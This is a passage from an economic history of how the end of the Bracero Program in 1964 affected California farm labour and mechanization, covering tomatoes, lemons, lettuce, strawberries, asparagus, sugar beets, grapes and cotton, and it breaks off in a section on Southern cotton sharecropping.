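Mechanization could have caused the end of the Bracero Program, rather than resulted from it. If growers already had machines by 1963, they might have stopped lobbying for braceros, and Congress might have ended the programme because farms no longer needed it. The rush to mechanize after 1964 would then have happened even if the programme had continued.

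Clemens and colleagues used votes in Congress to check whether growers had lost interest in the programme. Support fell sharply in 1963, but only among representatives of states that did not rely on it. Members from the states with the most braceros kept voting for it until the end, so their growers probably still wanted it.

Votes don't show how growers of different crops felt about the programme, though. Cotton growers with machines might have stopped caring about braceros while vegetable growers in the same state kept pressing their representatives. The test makes it unlikely that growers as a whole gave the programme up willingly, but it is weaker evidence about cotton growers, because machines had spread widely in cotton before 1964.

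### New inventions after 1964

Tomato growers bought a machine that already existed. To test whether labour scarcity also led to new machines, San counted patents for harvesting and mowing equipment between 1948 and 1985. A computer search assigned each patent to the first crop named in its text. San reports a total of 2,563 patents for 16 crops, but the figures for the individual crops add up to 2,463.

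San then compared crops much as Clemens and colleagues compared states, using the share of seasonal work that foreigners did in each crop in 1964. Each percentage point of foreign labour gave a crop about 3.3 per cent more patents a year after the exclusion than it would otherwise have had. For tomatoes, where foreigners did 26 per cent of the work, that implies about 2.3 times as many patents. Weighting patents by how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of quality, lowers the effect to 2.3 per cent per point.

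The raw counts show where this result comes from.

| Crops | Patents a year, 1948–64 | Patents a year, 1965–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten crops with 14–55% foreign labour | 13.4 | 26.5 | +99% |
| Cotton (4% foreign) | 29.1 | 13.2 | −54% |
| Five other crops with 2–4% foreign labour | 22.5 | 25.0 | +11% |

Cotton had nearly half of all the patents before 1965. Its count then fell by more than half, probably because the main inventions had already been made, and this decline widens the gap between crops with many foreign workers and crops with few. But patents for the ten crops that lost the most workers also doubled, far outpacing the other five. The main exception is grapes, whose patents rose from less than one a year to about six even though foreigners had done only 3 per cent of the seasonal work. Inventors must have had another reason to work on grapes.

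The effect was largest for inventions in the task that used the most labour, which fits the theory that scarce labour encourages machines that replace it. Harvesting took about half of all labour hours in the crops for which San had figures, and the effect there was 3.1 per cent per percentage point. The effect was 0.9 per cent for cultivation, which took about a quarter of the hours, and slightly negative for working the soil, which took less. Neither of the last two estimates is clearly different from zero.

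The crops that relied on braceros may have differed in other ways, so San repeated the analysis using only the differences in reliance that came from geography. Crops grown nearer the border, or in counties with more residents of Mexican origin in 1940, tended to have more foreign workers. The estimated effects on patents were between 3.0 and 4.9 per cent. San also found no sign that patents for the affected crops were already growing faster than those for other crops before 1965. Sixteen crops are still a small sample, and a patent does not guarantee that a machine will work in the field.

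Patents rose immediately, peaked three or four years after the exclusion, and stayed high for at least 15 years. San infers from the quick start that some inventions were nearly ready and needed only a "nudge", as the tomato harvester had. The later patents suggest that scarcity also prompted new work. But new inventions can't explain why farm pay didn't rise in 1965 and 1966, because few could have reached the fields by then. Growers had to rely on existing machines and smaller plantings in those years.

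### Why growers still lost

If machines replaced the braceros without any rise in pay, growers might have been no worse off. San tested this with farmland values, which reflect the profit that buyers expect from the land. San rated each county by the crops it grew and how much those crops depended on foreign workers, then tracked land values in the farm censuses from 1950 to 1982.

In states that had employed braceros, farmland in the more dependent counties lost value after the exclusion compared with farmland elsewhere, and it had not recovered by 1982. There was no such fall in counties growing the same kinds of crops in other states, so a general decline in those crops is unlikely to be the reason.

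The loss fits Martin and Mines's argument that cheap seasonal labour had raised the price of California land, in which case whoever owned the land in 1964 lost money when that labour went. The loss is also evidence against the idea that growers had been foolish to put off mechanizing and gained once they were forced to do it. San points out that growers hired braceros whenever they could and fought to keep them, which suggests they knew what was in their interest.

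San takes the timing of the fall as a sign that the exclusion was unexpected. Tomato growers had been preparing for it since 1959, so it can't have surprised everyone. But Congress had renewed the programme before, and buyers of land may have assumed it would again.

San combines this result with the state comparison and concludes that the exclusion hurt farm owners without helping domestic workers. But the two findings are hard to reconcile in the model that Clemens and colleagues use. It holds crop prices and equipment costs fixed, so land can lose value only if labour becomes more expensive. If farm pay didn't change, landowners should have lost nothing.

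Braceros may have cost growers less than the going wage, or done more work for it, so growers lost an advantage that wage surveys did not record. Or pay may have risen for hand work in crops such as lettuce and strawberries, where growers had no machines to replace workers, but for too few people to change a state average.

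## Lettuce, lemons, strawberries and asparagus: losing the same workers without a harvester

Farm pay rose no faster in the states that lost braceros than elsewhere, but it rose sharply for several California crops that growers had no machine to harvest. Runsten and LeVeen report that strawberry growers who had paid braceros $1.00 an hour in 1964 offered $1.25 in 1965 and then $1.40. The recommended piece rate for cutting white asparagus rose 20 per cent in 1965 and another 25 per cent in 1966. Picking and hauling a carton of lemons cost 46 cents in the 1963–64 season and 55 cents in the next. These increases would help explain why farmland lost value even though average farm pay showed no effect.

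Growers of these crops had depended on braceros almost as heavily as tomato growers had. The table combines Runsten and LeVeen's figures for 1963 with their estimates of how output and seasonal hand labour changed by 1976.

| Crop | Braceros' share of peak workers, 1963 | Growers' main response | Output | Hours of hand labour | Hours per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canning tomatoes | 85% | Harvester | +153% | −46% | −79% |
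| Lemons | 72% | Steadier jobs, faster picking | +41% | −39% | −57% |
| Lettuce | 69% | Reorganized crews | +59% | −30% | −56% |
| Strawberries | 67% | Sharecropping, higher yields | +84% | +80% | about 0 |
| Asparagus | 56% | White crop left California | −49% | −84% | −69% |

The figures for hours are rough. They come from two university reports written 14 years apart, and several crops in the full list show no change at all in hours per unit, which suggests that the later report sometimes reused the earlier figure. Still, asparagus workers lost a much larger share of their work than tomato workers did, even though they never faced a successful harvesting machine.

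### Why machines could not pick them

Philip Martin, an agricultural economist, writes in an analysis for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024) that crops harvested all at once are generally easier to mechanize than those workers must pick selectively, and that crops for processing are easier than those sold fresh. Canning tomatoes met both conditions once breeders developed plants whose fruit ripened together.

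The other crops ripened a little at a time. Asparagus cutters walked the fields every day of the season to find spears that were ready. Strawberry plants bore fruit for months, and growers kept them for more than one harvest. Citrus pickers had to return to each tree at least once. Martin and Mines add that a machine would have had to handle trees of different shapes and heights.

Most of this produce was also sold fresh, and shoppers can see bruises that canning could hide. When the University of California tested tree shakers on lemons, the machines produced three to seven times as much unmarketable fruit as hand pickers did. Writing for the Center for Immigration Studies in 2000, the agricultural researchers Sarig, Thompson and Brown considered such damage the main obstacle to harvesting fresh produce by machine.

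### Lemons: fewer people, longer jobs

Ventura County grew about half of California's lemons. Its 737 growers left most of the picking to 13 packing-house organizations, so a few managers could change how thousands of people worked. They had done so once already, in late 1944, when the county introduced a new way of paying pickers that the University of California had devised after strikes between 1941 and 1943.

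Under the system described in *Lemon Picking and the Ventura County Tree Production Incentive Wage System* (Smith, Seamount and Mills, 1965), managers set a rate per box for each combination of tree height, yield and fruit size. A single rate would have been unfair, because pickers could fill boxes more than three times as fast in some orchards as in others. On trees 9½ to 12 feet tall, with 1 to 1½ boxes of small fruit each, experienced pickers averaged 3.1 boxes an hour. If managers wanted the average picker to earn $1.37 an hour, they divided that by 3.1 and paid 44 cents a box. In the slowest orchards, the same calculation gave 95 cents.

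Pickers worked about 40 per cent faster under the new system, so growers needed about 29 per cent fewer of them. Between 1947 and 1964 the picking rate rose by another 24 per cent. But because managers set the rate per box from a target for hourly pay, they could cut the rate as crews sped up. If the pickers in the example worked a quarter faster, the formula would lower their rate to 35 cents a box and leave their pay at $1.37 an hour. Ventura's crews, mostly braceros by the mid-1950s, averaged 95 cents an hour in 1947 and 96 cents in 1959. Their pay then rose to $1.30 by 1964.

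After 1964 growers needed pickers who would stay, and many recruited Mexicans with "green cards", the permit for permanent residents. A Mexican citizen could then get one fairly easily with a written job offer from a US employer, and many applicants were former braceros. George Murphy, a US senator from California, said the number of these green-card workers grew by 35,000 between 1964 and 1965. If he was right, the additional workers could have replaced about a fifth of the braceros admitted in 1964. Runsten and LeVeen concede that some workers described at the time as green-card holders may have had no papers.

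Unlike braceros, whose contracts tied them to farm work, green-card holders could take any job, so lemon growers' associations offered paid holidays, health plans and a guaranteed minimum wage. Ripe lemons keep on the tree, so managers could spread the harvest over more of the year, and they trained pickers to prune during slack periods. New pickers had two months to become fast enough to earn more than the minimum at piece rates, and the associations did not rehire those who failed.

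Runsten and LeVeen reproduce the records of one association of 300 growers. The last column follows from its totals for boxes and hours.

| Year | Pickers employed | Average days worked | Total hours | Boxes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 8,517 | 17 | 1,286,000 | 3.4 |
| 1966 | 6,611 | 31 | 1,833,000 | 3.9 |
| 1968 | 3,870 | 46 | 1,614,000 | 4.7 |
| 1970 | 3,483 | 47 | 1,316,000 | 4.8 |
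| 1972 | 3,335 | 55 | 1,599,000 | 4.3 |

In 1965 the association found plenty of people, but they worked only 17 days each on average. By 1972 it was picking nearly as many lemons as in 1966 with half as many people. About three-quarters of that reduction came from lower turnover, and the rest from faster picking and a slightly smaller crop. Total hours fell by only 13 per cent, and if each picker had worked only as many hours as in 1966, the association would have needed about 5,800 pickers in 1972 instead of 3,335.

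This is the most direct evidence that growers could end a shortage without machines. An association that must find 8,500 people a year may well run short in a district where 3,300 steady workers could do the work. Unlike the tomato harvester, the change kept most of the work, but several thousand people who used to get a few weeks of picking no longer did.

It didn't ruin the growers either. Hourly pay rose by more than 50 per cent, while the cost of picking a box rose by less than 20 per cent. Runsten and LeVeen date both increases from 1966, but the increases fit the association's output figures only if they start in 1965. Boxes per hour rose by 28 per cent from 1965 to 1972, but by only 11 per cent from 1966 to 1972. Consumer prices rose by about a third from 1965 to 1972, so picking a box became cheaper in real terms while pickers' real pay went up.

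California lemon growers' average income after picking and cultivation costs rose from $97 an acre in 1964 to $281 in 1967. Smaller crops had probably raised the price of lemons. The area of young trees in California and Arizona grew from 2,800 acres in the last full season with braceros to 12,600 three seasons later, so growers evidently expected the good years to last.

The lemon case is weaker evidence about whether Americans would have done the work. *New Migrants vs. Old Migrants* (Mines and Anzaldua Montoya, 1982) found virtually no US-born workers competing for jobs in Ventura's citrus harvest in 1981. Better pay and steadier work kept pickers in the orchards, but the pickers were still Mexican immigrants, and growers could recruit them legally only because the government let them settle.

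### Lettuce: a harvester that growers turned down

Lettuce growers had already changed their methods once to use more braceros. In the early 1950s a new way of cooling lettuce let them pack it in the field, and they replaced unionized packing-shed workers with Mexican field hands. In 1960 a major strike broke out in the lettuce fields of the Imperial Valley, near the Mexican border, and growers began looking for ways to use fewer workers.

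The University of California started work on a lettuce harvester in 1962. Its engineers decided that nobody could breed iceberg lettuce to mature all at once, so the machine would have to test each head for maturity. The first version did this with a pressure sensor linked to an electronic memory, and a later one measured the density of the heads with gamma rays. A commercially licensed test model was in the field by late 1964, just as the braceros were leaving.

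Growers didn't adopt the machine. It was expensive and likely to need constant repairs, and it couldn't trim the lettuce. Hand cutters trim each head as they cut it, but growers using the machine would have had to pay people to trim separately, making their labour costs higher than with hand cutting.

Growers kept their old crews instead. They seem to have sponsored their most reliable braceros for green cards, a change that was apparently complete by 1966. They also replaced hourly wages with a piece rate based on the whole crew's output. Each member's pay depended on everyone else's speed, so crews kept up their own pace and needed little supervision. By the early 1980s, according to Martin and Mines, cutters and packers in the Salinas Valley could earn $15 to $20 an hour at busy times, while the people who thinned, hoed and wrapped lettuce earned $4 to $6.

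Tomato growers could hardly have done the same. Lettuce needed only about 6,000 harvest workers, compared with 40,000 for tomatoes, and lettuce crews could work almost all year by moving between Arizona and northern California. Runsten and LeVeen also argue that the tomato harvester helped growers of other crops, because displaced tomato pickers looked for work elsewhere. If tomato growers had still been hiring tens of thousands of people each autumn, lemon and lettuce growers might have had to pay considerably more. The success of lemon and lettuce growers therefore doesn't prove that every crop could have done without machines at the same time.

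Steady, skilled crews were also easier to organize, and lettuce workers were among the first farm workers to form a union. After strikes and boycotts, growers paid for more research on the harvester, and inventors patented more machines for lettuce and other crops that had relied on foreign workers. But in 1983 growers still cut lettuce by hand. Martin and Mines explain that shipping it to the East Coast often cost as much as growing it, and a machine could not guarantee that every head would be fit to sell.

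### Strawberries: sharecroppers and higher yields

In 1963 a University of California publication predicted that without seasonal labour, large strawberry growers would probably give up, leaving a much smaller industry of family and tenant farms. This was a reasonable prediction because harvesting made up well over half of the cost of growing strawberries, and in one survey of 17 large growers, braceros did 95 per cent of the picking in 1963. Growers also faced competition from Mexico, where freezing plants paid workers $1.56 a day.

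Production fell by 22 per cent in 1965 and did not recover until 1968. But employment fell more sharply, by 41 per cent, from an average of 4,563 worker-years in 1961–64 to 2,695 in 1965, while the crop was only about 20 per cent below its average for those years. Growers had paid braceros by the hour so that they would pick carefully, and had found it easy to make them work fast. In 1965 some growers began offering $1.10 an hour plus 25 cents a crate. Pickers paid this way earned over $2.00 an hour, twice what braceros had earned, and output per worker-year across the industry rose by more than a third.

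Much like the lemon associations, some smaller growers kept a core of loyal workers. They sponsored former braceros and planted other crops to lengthen the season. Many large growers went back to sharecropping, which had been common in California strawberries until the government interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

Under this arrangement, a sharecropper looked after three to five acres. The landowner supplied the land, plants and spraying, and took half of the gross returns. The sharecropper paid the pickers out of the other half, and so bore any rise in wages. Most sharecroppers were former farm workers of Mexican descent, who hired through relatives and other personal contacts. Martin and Mines report that sharecroppers often paid less than the minimum wage, and that most strawberry pickers around Watsonville were undocumented. The arrangement also protected landowners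 from the United Farm Workers, because the union regarded sharecroppers as farmers.

Strawberry growers also invested in better plants. From 1959 to 1973 they gave the university an average of about $48,500 a year for research on yields, which rose from 12.7 tons an acre in 1964 to 20 tons in 1978. The total crop more than doubled over the same period, and all the extra fruit had to be picked. On Acemoglu's reasoning, scarce labour should discourage technology that makes each worker more productive without replacing any. But strawberry labour did not stay scarce for long. Martin and Mines say the availability of low-cost Mexican workers was crucial to the industry's recovery in the 1970s.

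### White asparagus: from California to Taiwan and Mexico

White asparagus grows under mounded soil, and workers cut it eight to ten inches below the surface, which is harder than cutting green asparagus. Yet growers paid less for it from 1960 to 1963. In 1963 the recommended piece rate was $3.80 per 100 pounds for white asparagus and $4.10 for green. Braceros did much more of the white harvest than of the green. By 1966 growers paid $6.15 for white and $4.95 for green, a strong sign that the bracero programme had held down pay for the harder job.

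Canners bought the entire white asparagus crop, so appearance mattered less than it did for fresh vegetables, and a machine came fairly close to working. A San Jose firm had built a harvester in 1951, but growers had little use for it while they could hire braceros. The university revived it in 1964 and tested it for two years. Runsten and LeVeen judge that it worked about as well as the early tomato harvesters. But by 1967 little white asparagus was left to harvest. US canners packed 80 million pounds of it in 1963, 31 million in 1965 and 6 million in 1970.

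Taiwan had taken over the export market. It imported American technology in 1963 and began canning white asparagus for Western Europe, where most of the customers were. In 1964 the United States supplied 76 per cent of West Germany's canned asparagus imports and Taiwan 1 per cent. By 1971 Taiwan supplied 95 per cent. Del Monte, the main American producer, later moved its white asparagus operation to Mexico and exported to the United States from there.

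It is hard to say how much of this the Bracero exclusion caused. American canning of white asparagus had already fallen by 19 per cent in 1964, when growers still had braceros, and Taiwan would have been a serious competitor anyway. California's harvest of green asparagus for canning held steady until 1969, but that crop depended less on both braceros and exports, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the exclusion mattered. Runsten and LeVeen think that without Taiwan, California might have mechanized the crop within a few years. Either way, growers who warned that they could not continue without braceros were right in this case.

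### The forecast that seasonal workers would disappear

In the late 1960s the US Department of Labor commissioned *Fruit and vegetable harvest mechanization*, a three-volume study of how harvest machines would affect farm workers. The second volume covers jobs (Cargill and Rossmiller, 1969) and the third covers policy (Rossmiller and Cargill, 1970). According to Martin's account for the Center for Immigration Studies, the study concluded that most of the machines then in development would succeed and that farms would need no seasonal workers within a decade. Researchers urged the government to start training farm workers for other jobs.

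The forecast was more reasonable than it looks now, because tomato growers had just switched to machines in about five years. Sarig and his colleagues report that machine harvesting of tart cherries and prunes rose from less than 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent within six to eight years of the Bracero exclusion. But all three crops went mainly to processors, and the forecast required similar success with fresh produce. By 1976 the average hours needed to harvest an acre of fruit, nuts or vegetables had fallen by only 20 per cent. In 2000 growers still harvested at least a fifth of US vegetable acreage and two-fifths of fruit acreage entirely by hand.

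Martin blames the failure on a growing supply of workers and on lawsuits over public research. The lawsuits can't explain much of it, since the one against the University of California began only in 1979, when the forecast decade was nearly over. The supply of workers is a better explanation. More Mexicans came north without papers during the 1970s, many through friends and relatives who had been braceros, and growers responded by planting more crops that needed hand labour. Sarig and his colleagues say the supply stayed good from 1980 to 1995, so growers "were not forced to change". Runsten and LeVeen, who are sympathetic to farm workers, agree that cheap labour delayed mechanization.

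In 1986 Congress tried to reduce the supply of unauthorized workers by fining employers who knowingly hired them. *Farm Labor Contractors, Turnover and IRCA's Impact on the Farm Labor Market* (Taylor and Thilmany, 1991) found no sign that the law had made growers less reliant on new immigrants.

But fewer migrants alone would not have made the forecast come true. By 1972 asparagus researchers had tested more than 16 harvesting systems and expected no breakthrough soon. Unauthorized migration from Mexico slowed after 2008, but robots still pick few US strawberries. Cheap labour probably delayed mechanization most in crops such as lettuce, where engineers had a nearly working design.

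New migrants also gave growers less reason to offer good jobs. Mines and Anzaldua Montoya found that young Mexicans with little legal protection were displacing the settled pickers who had won better pay and benefits in Ventura's citrus orchards. In the early 1980s about half of the county's citrus pickers still worked under union contracts, which barred growers from using labour contractors. As the union lost those contracts, growers turned to contractors, who generally paid less and offered few benefits.

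The Los Angeles Times' *Lords of Agriculture* (1993) reported that all but two of the county's citrus operations used only contractors' workers for the harvest. Limoneira, one of the largest growers, hired all its own workers until 1985. Its vice president of farming, Chris Taylor, said that California farms "cannot afford to directly hire workers and provide all of the benefits".

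## Sugar beets, cotton and grapes in California: how one crop's machine left another short of workers

Lemon, lettuce and strawberry growers ran short of pickers because the government had stopped supplying workers. In other California crops, machines seem to have made workers harder to find. A farm that mechanized planting but not picking came to depend more on short-term migrants. When machines took over one harvest, migrants had less reason to travel to the next one.

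### Sugar beets: a harvester, but nothing to thin with

According to Runsten and LeVeen, beet growers already did most of their ploughing, planting and cultivating with machines around 1900. Two jobs still needed many workers. In spring, they thinned the seedlings, because an ordinary beet seed is a cluster that produces several plants. In autumn, they lifted the beets and cut off the tops, one of the most exhausting jobs in farming. The sugar refiners recruited workers from overseas, and set workers of different races against one another to break strikes and hold down pay.

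Research on mechanizing sugar beets began when workers were plentiful. The University of California and the US Department of Agriculture started a joint study in 1931, early in the Depression, when Californian farm pay fell from about 35 cents an hour to 15. The US Beet Sugar Association helped pay for faster work after 1938. By 1940 the university and the Blackwelder company, which later built the tomato harvester, had a promising prototype.

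Growers adopted it during the war. In 1942 California's beet acreage dropped from 170,000 to 70,000 because growers expected a shortage of workers and did not contract for their full acreage, according to Roy Bainer, dean of engineering at the university's Davis campus, in a history of mechanization published in 1969 with Sims's *Introduction to the Symposium*. Like the tomato growers of 1959, they were acting on a forecast. It was reasonable, since farms were soon bringing in American Indians from reservations in the Southwest to harvest beets.

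By 1943 growers had settled for a crude harvester and seed processed so that each piece sent up fewer plants, and refiners had settled for badly topped beets. Runsten and LeVeen think the refiners made the decision, helped by wartime price guarantees. Machines harvested the whole California crop by the end of the war, although a university article, *Improved sugar beet harvester* (1948), still called for more development. Other states mechanized more slowly. Machines harvested 12 per cent of all US beets in 1945 and the entire crop by 1958.

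Thinning proved harder to mechanize, because thinning machines reduced yields too much to be worth using. In 1956 breeders perfected a seed that produces a single plant, and growers hoped to space these seeds so precisely that nobody would need to thin the plants. The number of braceros thinning beets in California fell from 4,560 in 1958 to 2,670 in 1963, even though the beet acreage grew by more than half. But in 1976 workers still did about 40 per cent of the thinning and 90 per cent of the hoeing by hand. Runsten and LeVeen attribute the delay to the arrival of many Mexicans without papers.

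The beet harvester made it easier for growers of other crops to find workers, because beet growers no longer competed for them in autumn, the busiest season on California farms. The hand work that remained in beets came in spring, when few other crops needed workers.

Even so, braceros made up 61 per cent of the thinning workforce in 1958 and 49 per cent in 1963, so officials were still certifying that domestic workers were unavailable. Since spring was a slack season, the more likely problem was that few people would stoop over beets for the pay on offer.

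### Why a planting machine can make harvests harder to staff

Suppose a farm employs 20 local people to plant and cultivate, and needs 60 for a four-week harvest. The 20 help with the picking, so the grower has to find 40 more. A tractor then cuts the planting crew to 5. The harvest still takes 60 people, so 55 must come from elsewhere for four weeks' work. If the tractor also allows the farm to plant 50% more land, the harvest takes 90 people and the grower must find 85, more than twice as many as before the tractor, even though the farm uses less labour per acre.

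Olmstead and Rhode, in *A History of California Agriculture*, report that a California farm in 1929 was almost 20 times as likely to have a tractor as one in Mississippi. A farm newspaper described two men planting 100 acres of cotton in a day. But seasonal workers picked the crop by hand, at piece rates. Labour contractors recruited and supervised them, and the grower might never meet them. Many workers moved from crop to crop, whereas tenants in the South stayed on their plots all year.

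This effect is almost a matter of arithmetic, and canning tomatoes are another clear example. But it does not cause a shortage by itself. For decades, enough migrants came to California to meet the sharper peaks in demand for labour, and growers ran short of workers only if something stopped the migrants from coming.

### Taking one crop out of a migrant's year

Barnett and colleagues estimated that the harvest jobs most exposed to machines in the late 1970s lasted six weeks on average. Few people could live on one such job, so a grower's supply of pickers depended on what nearby farms grew.

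The first growers to plant labour-intensive crops had benefited from sharing workers with other crops. Runsten and LeVeen describe how sugar beets brought workers into districts but left them idle for part of the year, which encouraged farmers to plant strawberries, which were picked in a different season. Olmstead and Rhode make a similar point about wheat and fruit, which needed workers at different times and together offered steadier employment.

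Cotton and grapes shared workers in the same way. They grew in the same part of the Central Valley, and cotton pickers came two or three weeks early to pick grapes. In *Economics of Mechanical Cotton Harvesting*, Hedges and Bailey (1954) counted 25 mechanical cotton pickers in California in 1946 and 3,700 in 1951, when the machines harvested 54 per cent of the crop. Growers bought the machines mainly to cut costs. A study of 63 machines in 1949 found that hand picking cost $45.00 a bale and machine picking $25.76, including losses from cotton left in the field and the lower price of machine-picked cotton.

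Bainer recalled that a delegation of grape growers came to the university soon afterwards. They said many of the workers they counted on had not come to the area because there was no cotton for them to pick. They asked the university to start work on a grape harvester immediately, and it began a research programme.

A hypothetical example shows why a worker might stop coming even though grape growers were offering the same pay as before. The worker lives several hundred miles away, can earn $45 a week at home and spends $100 on the journey.

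| | Grapes, then cotton | Grapes only |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of picking | 13 | 3 |
| Earnings at $60 a week | $780 | $180 |
| Left after paying for the journey | $680 | $80 |
| Earnings from staying at home for those weeks | $585 | $135 |
| Gain or loss from going | +$95 | −$55 |

When cotton growers offered ten weeks of work, the wages they paid covered most of the cost of bringing pickers to the vineyards. Without that work, grape growers would have to pay about $78 a week, 31 per cent more than before, to make the journey worthwhile. At the old wage, they would face a real shortage that they had not caused.

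The worker has lost 13 weeks of picking, ten because a machine took over the cotton and three because the grapes were no longer worth the trip. Looking at one crop at a time misses this kind of displacement, because a grape harvester would then fill jobs that nobody was doing and would seem to displace no one.

The example depends on workers having to pay for the journey. Someone who lives beside the vineyard has no fare to pay and would still rather pick grapes for $60 than earn $45 elsewhere. Losing cotton work gives local workers a reason to look for more work in other crops. The timing of the harvests also matters, because a cotton machine frees workers for any crop that ripens at the same time as cotton, as the beet harvester did for other autumn crops. Growers are most likely to lose workers when they rely on migrants and their own harvest is too short to justify the journey.

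In the early 1960s, fruit growers in Santa Clara County, south of San Francisco, resisted an attempt to mechanize the prune harvest because they thought it would become harder to find people to pick their other fruit, such as apricots. Their objection is unusual in the history of these machines because it came from employers who wanted to protect their supply of labour.

Mechanization did disrupt some migrants' routes. In the 1970s an analyst at the state housing department told Science for the People that it was leaving "gaps in the traditional south to north itinerary". Flavio Martinez, the former bracero, also picked apricots and gathered prunes and walnuts, but he earned most of his year's income in the eight weeks of the tomato harvest. If people like him left the district when sorting jobs disappeared, apricot growers would have lost pickers too.

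### Testing the growers' account

The evidence for the link between cotton and grapes is thin. Bainer was repeating what growers had told the university, and Runsten and LeVeen take the story from him. The growers wanted publicly funded research, so they had reason to describe their difficulties as severe. The Santa Clara case, from a 1964 report, shows what growers feared but doesn't establish whether it happened.

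The account of cotton has better support. *Studies on Mechanization of Cotton Farming in California* (Tavernetti and Miller, 1954) reports that machines picked less than 10 per cent of the crop in 1948 and 67 per cent in 1952. The number of harvest workers at the seasonal peak fell from about 117,000, although the cotton acreage rose from 804,000 to 1.4 million. People still picked a third of that larger crop by hand. If yields were similar, that was about 460,000 acres, down from more than 720,000 in 1948. Grape pickers could therefore still find plenty of cotton to pick, at least in the machine's first years.

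Bainer gives a second origin for the grape research. After the war, his department reviewed which crops still lacked machines and put raisin and wine grapes on its list. The delegation may therefore have sped up work the engineers already intended to do. *Machine Harvesting of Grapes* (Winkler and Lamouria, 1956), an early account of their work, describes in its subtitle a way to steady the demand for labour over the year by moving some harvest work into the growing season.

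Raisin growers neither mechanized nor gave up, which suggests that the shortage was not both severe and lasting. In 1964 raisin grapes took 21.5 million hours of hand labour, more than any of the other 25 California crops in Runsten and LeVeen's list, and in 1976 they still took 20.1 million. Growers had not replaced the missing workers with braceros, since foreigners did only about 3 per cent of the seasonal work in US grapes in 1964. They evidently found other pickers, though these figures do not include the wages they had to pay.

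Machines for raisins were still on trial more than 20 years after cotton growers had mechanized. Pickers had about 30 days to cut the grapes and lay them on paper trays between the rows to dry. *Production Costs and Consumer Acceptance of Dried-on-the-Vine Raisins* (Enochian, Zehner and colleagues, 1976) estimated that this cost $109 a ton in 1974. A machine that laid the grapes on a continuous paper tray cut the cost to about $98, but farmers had used it commercially on only 30 acres. Other growers would have had to change how they managed their vines, and perhaps buy new equipment, to save about a tenth. Machines harvested just over 16 per cent of the state's raisin-type grape acreage around 2013 and nearly 30 per cent in 2019, according to Growing Produce's *Mechanically Harvested Raisin Acreage up to Nearly 30%*.

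Wine grapes were easier to mechanize, but growers adopted the machines slowly. In *Mechanical harvesting of grapes for the winery*, Christensen (1975) counted about 100 harvesters in California and estimated that they picked less than 10 per cent of the state's grape tonnage. Johnson, in *Mechanical Harvesting of Wine Grapes*, calculated that at 1972 costs, a farm with average yields of eight tons an acre needed 220 acres for a machine to match the cost of hand picking. Growers also worried about damaged vines and poorer wine. Huffman reports that by 2012 machines harvested a large share of the state's wine grapes.

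The main exception in San's comparison of crops is grapes, for which patents rose after 1964. The United Farm Workers' boycott of table grapes in 1967 and 1968 may explain the rise, as may the growth of California's wine grape acreage, which more than doubled between 1963 and 1976 and gave inventors a bigger market. The loss of cotton pickers is a less likely cause, because cotton growers had bought most of their machines a decade before the rise.

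The best data on workers come from Kern County, a cotton and grape district at the southern end of the Central Valley. William Metzler, an agricultural economist, studied a random sample of 696 farm workers there in 1961 and published the results in *The Farm Worker In A Changing Agriculture* (1964) and *Farm Mechanization And Labor Stabilization* (1965). He found that the cotton machines had ended the county's seasonal peak in demand for labour and that its seasonal workers were "greatly under-utilized". Migrant crews were still arriving and taking jobs from local people.

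This is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of workers. Kern County had people who wanted more work, and outsiders were still coming to compete with them ten years after cotton growers began to mechanize. However, a survey of people working in the county could not count those who had stopped coming. Metzler blamed much of the underemployment on workers' "prejudices" against certain kinds of farm work, so grape growers could have lacked pickers even while cotton workers nearby were idle. But the workers may have been turning down jobs that paid too little for the effort. Metzler thought growers could build a dependable local workforce by organizing recruitment better, much as Ventura's lemon associations did a few years later.

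A stronger test, which nobody seems to have done, would compare grape districts near cotton fields with those far away. If cotton-picking machines reduced the supply of grape pickers, pay for picking grapes should have risen faster near the cotton fields in the early 1950s.

Santa Clara's growers did not stop the prune machine. Fridley wrote in 1969 that growers on the Pacific Coast already harvested prunes extensively by shaking the trees and catching the fruit. Hand labour in California prunes fell by 83 per cent between 1964 and 1976, while the crop shrank by only 5 per cent. Over roughly the same years, apricot output fell by 14 per cent and hand labour per ton of apricots halved, so apricot growers needed far fewer pickers too. The state totals can't show whether they had trouble finding enough pickers, so the fall in output may not be the result growers had feared.

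### Cotton machines and the votes for braceros

Cotton machines may also have helped leave California's tomato and other vegetable growers short of workers, by weakening support in Congress for the Bracero Program. Runsten and LeVeen cite an argument by Hawley (1966) that Texas cotton growers lost interest in the programme once they had machines, which left California's vegetable growers without their strongest allies. Machines picked 43 per cent of US cotton in 1959 and 70 per cent in 1962. Over those three years, the number of foreign workers in cotton at the seasonal peak fell from 187,100 to 25,900, and California's share of all Mexican contract workers rose from 34 to 60 per cent. Texas's senators voted against extending the programme.

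In the votes that Clemens and colleagues studied, support held up among representatives of the states with the most braceros, which is evidence against a simple version of this. Cotton growers also had reasons besides machines to stop hiring braceros, since most of the drop came between 1961 and 1962, when the new wage rule took effect. One Texas congressman said his constituents would rather have no programme than work under the new restrictions. Cotton growers could take that position because they had a machine to use instead, while tomato growers had barely begun to use theirs in 1962.

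## Cotton in the American South: did workers leave first or were they pushed out?

California's cotton growers hired pickers by the season and switched to machines within a few years of the Second World War. Machines spread more slowly in the older cotton states of the South, where most pickers lived close to the fields all year. A planter who bought a picking machine there was also deciding whether families would keep their homes. Many of those families were Black, and Southern planters mechanized during the Great Migration, when millions of Black people left the South between about 1910 and 1970.

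Planters said that workers left first and machines then took over the jobs they had given up, as the shortage argument requires. In the early 1950s, planter after planter in the Mississippi Delta insisted that machines had displaced "not one family, not one person". But Mae Bertha Carter, a former farm worker, remembered that soon after the mechanical pickers arrived, "we was told to leave the farm". Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, quote both accounts and try to measure how much truth there is in each. They point out that the federal government heavily subsidized mechanization and did almost nothing for the workers it harmed.

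### Why planters did without tractors

Under sharecropping, a planter divided the land into small plots and gave each to a family for a year. The family received housing, advances of food or money, and a share of the crop as pay.

The yearly sharecropping contract suited the cotton harvest. Cotton ripens over two or three months, so workers picked each field two or three times. Rain or damp could stain the fibre, and rain could also knock it into the mud. *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove, 2005) reports that dry weather gave Western growers three times as many harvest hours as planters in the Delta and five times as many as farmers in the Southeast. It argues that sharecropping gave planters pickers who lived on the land and had a reason to pick cleanly, because dirty cotton lowered the value of their share.

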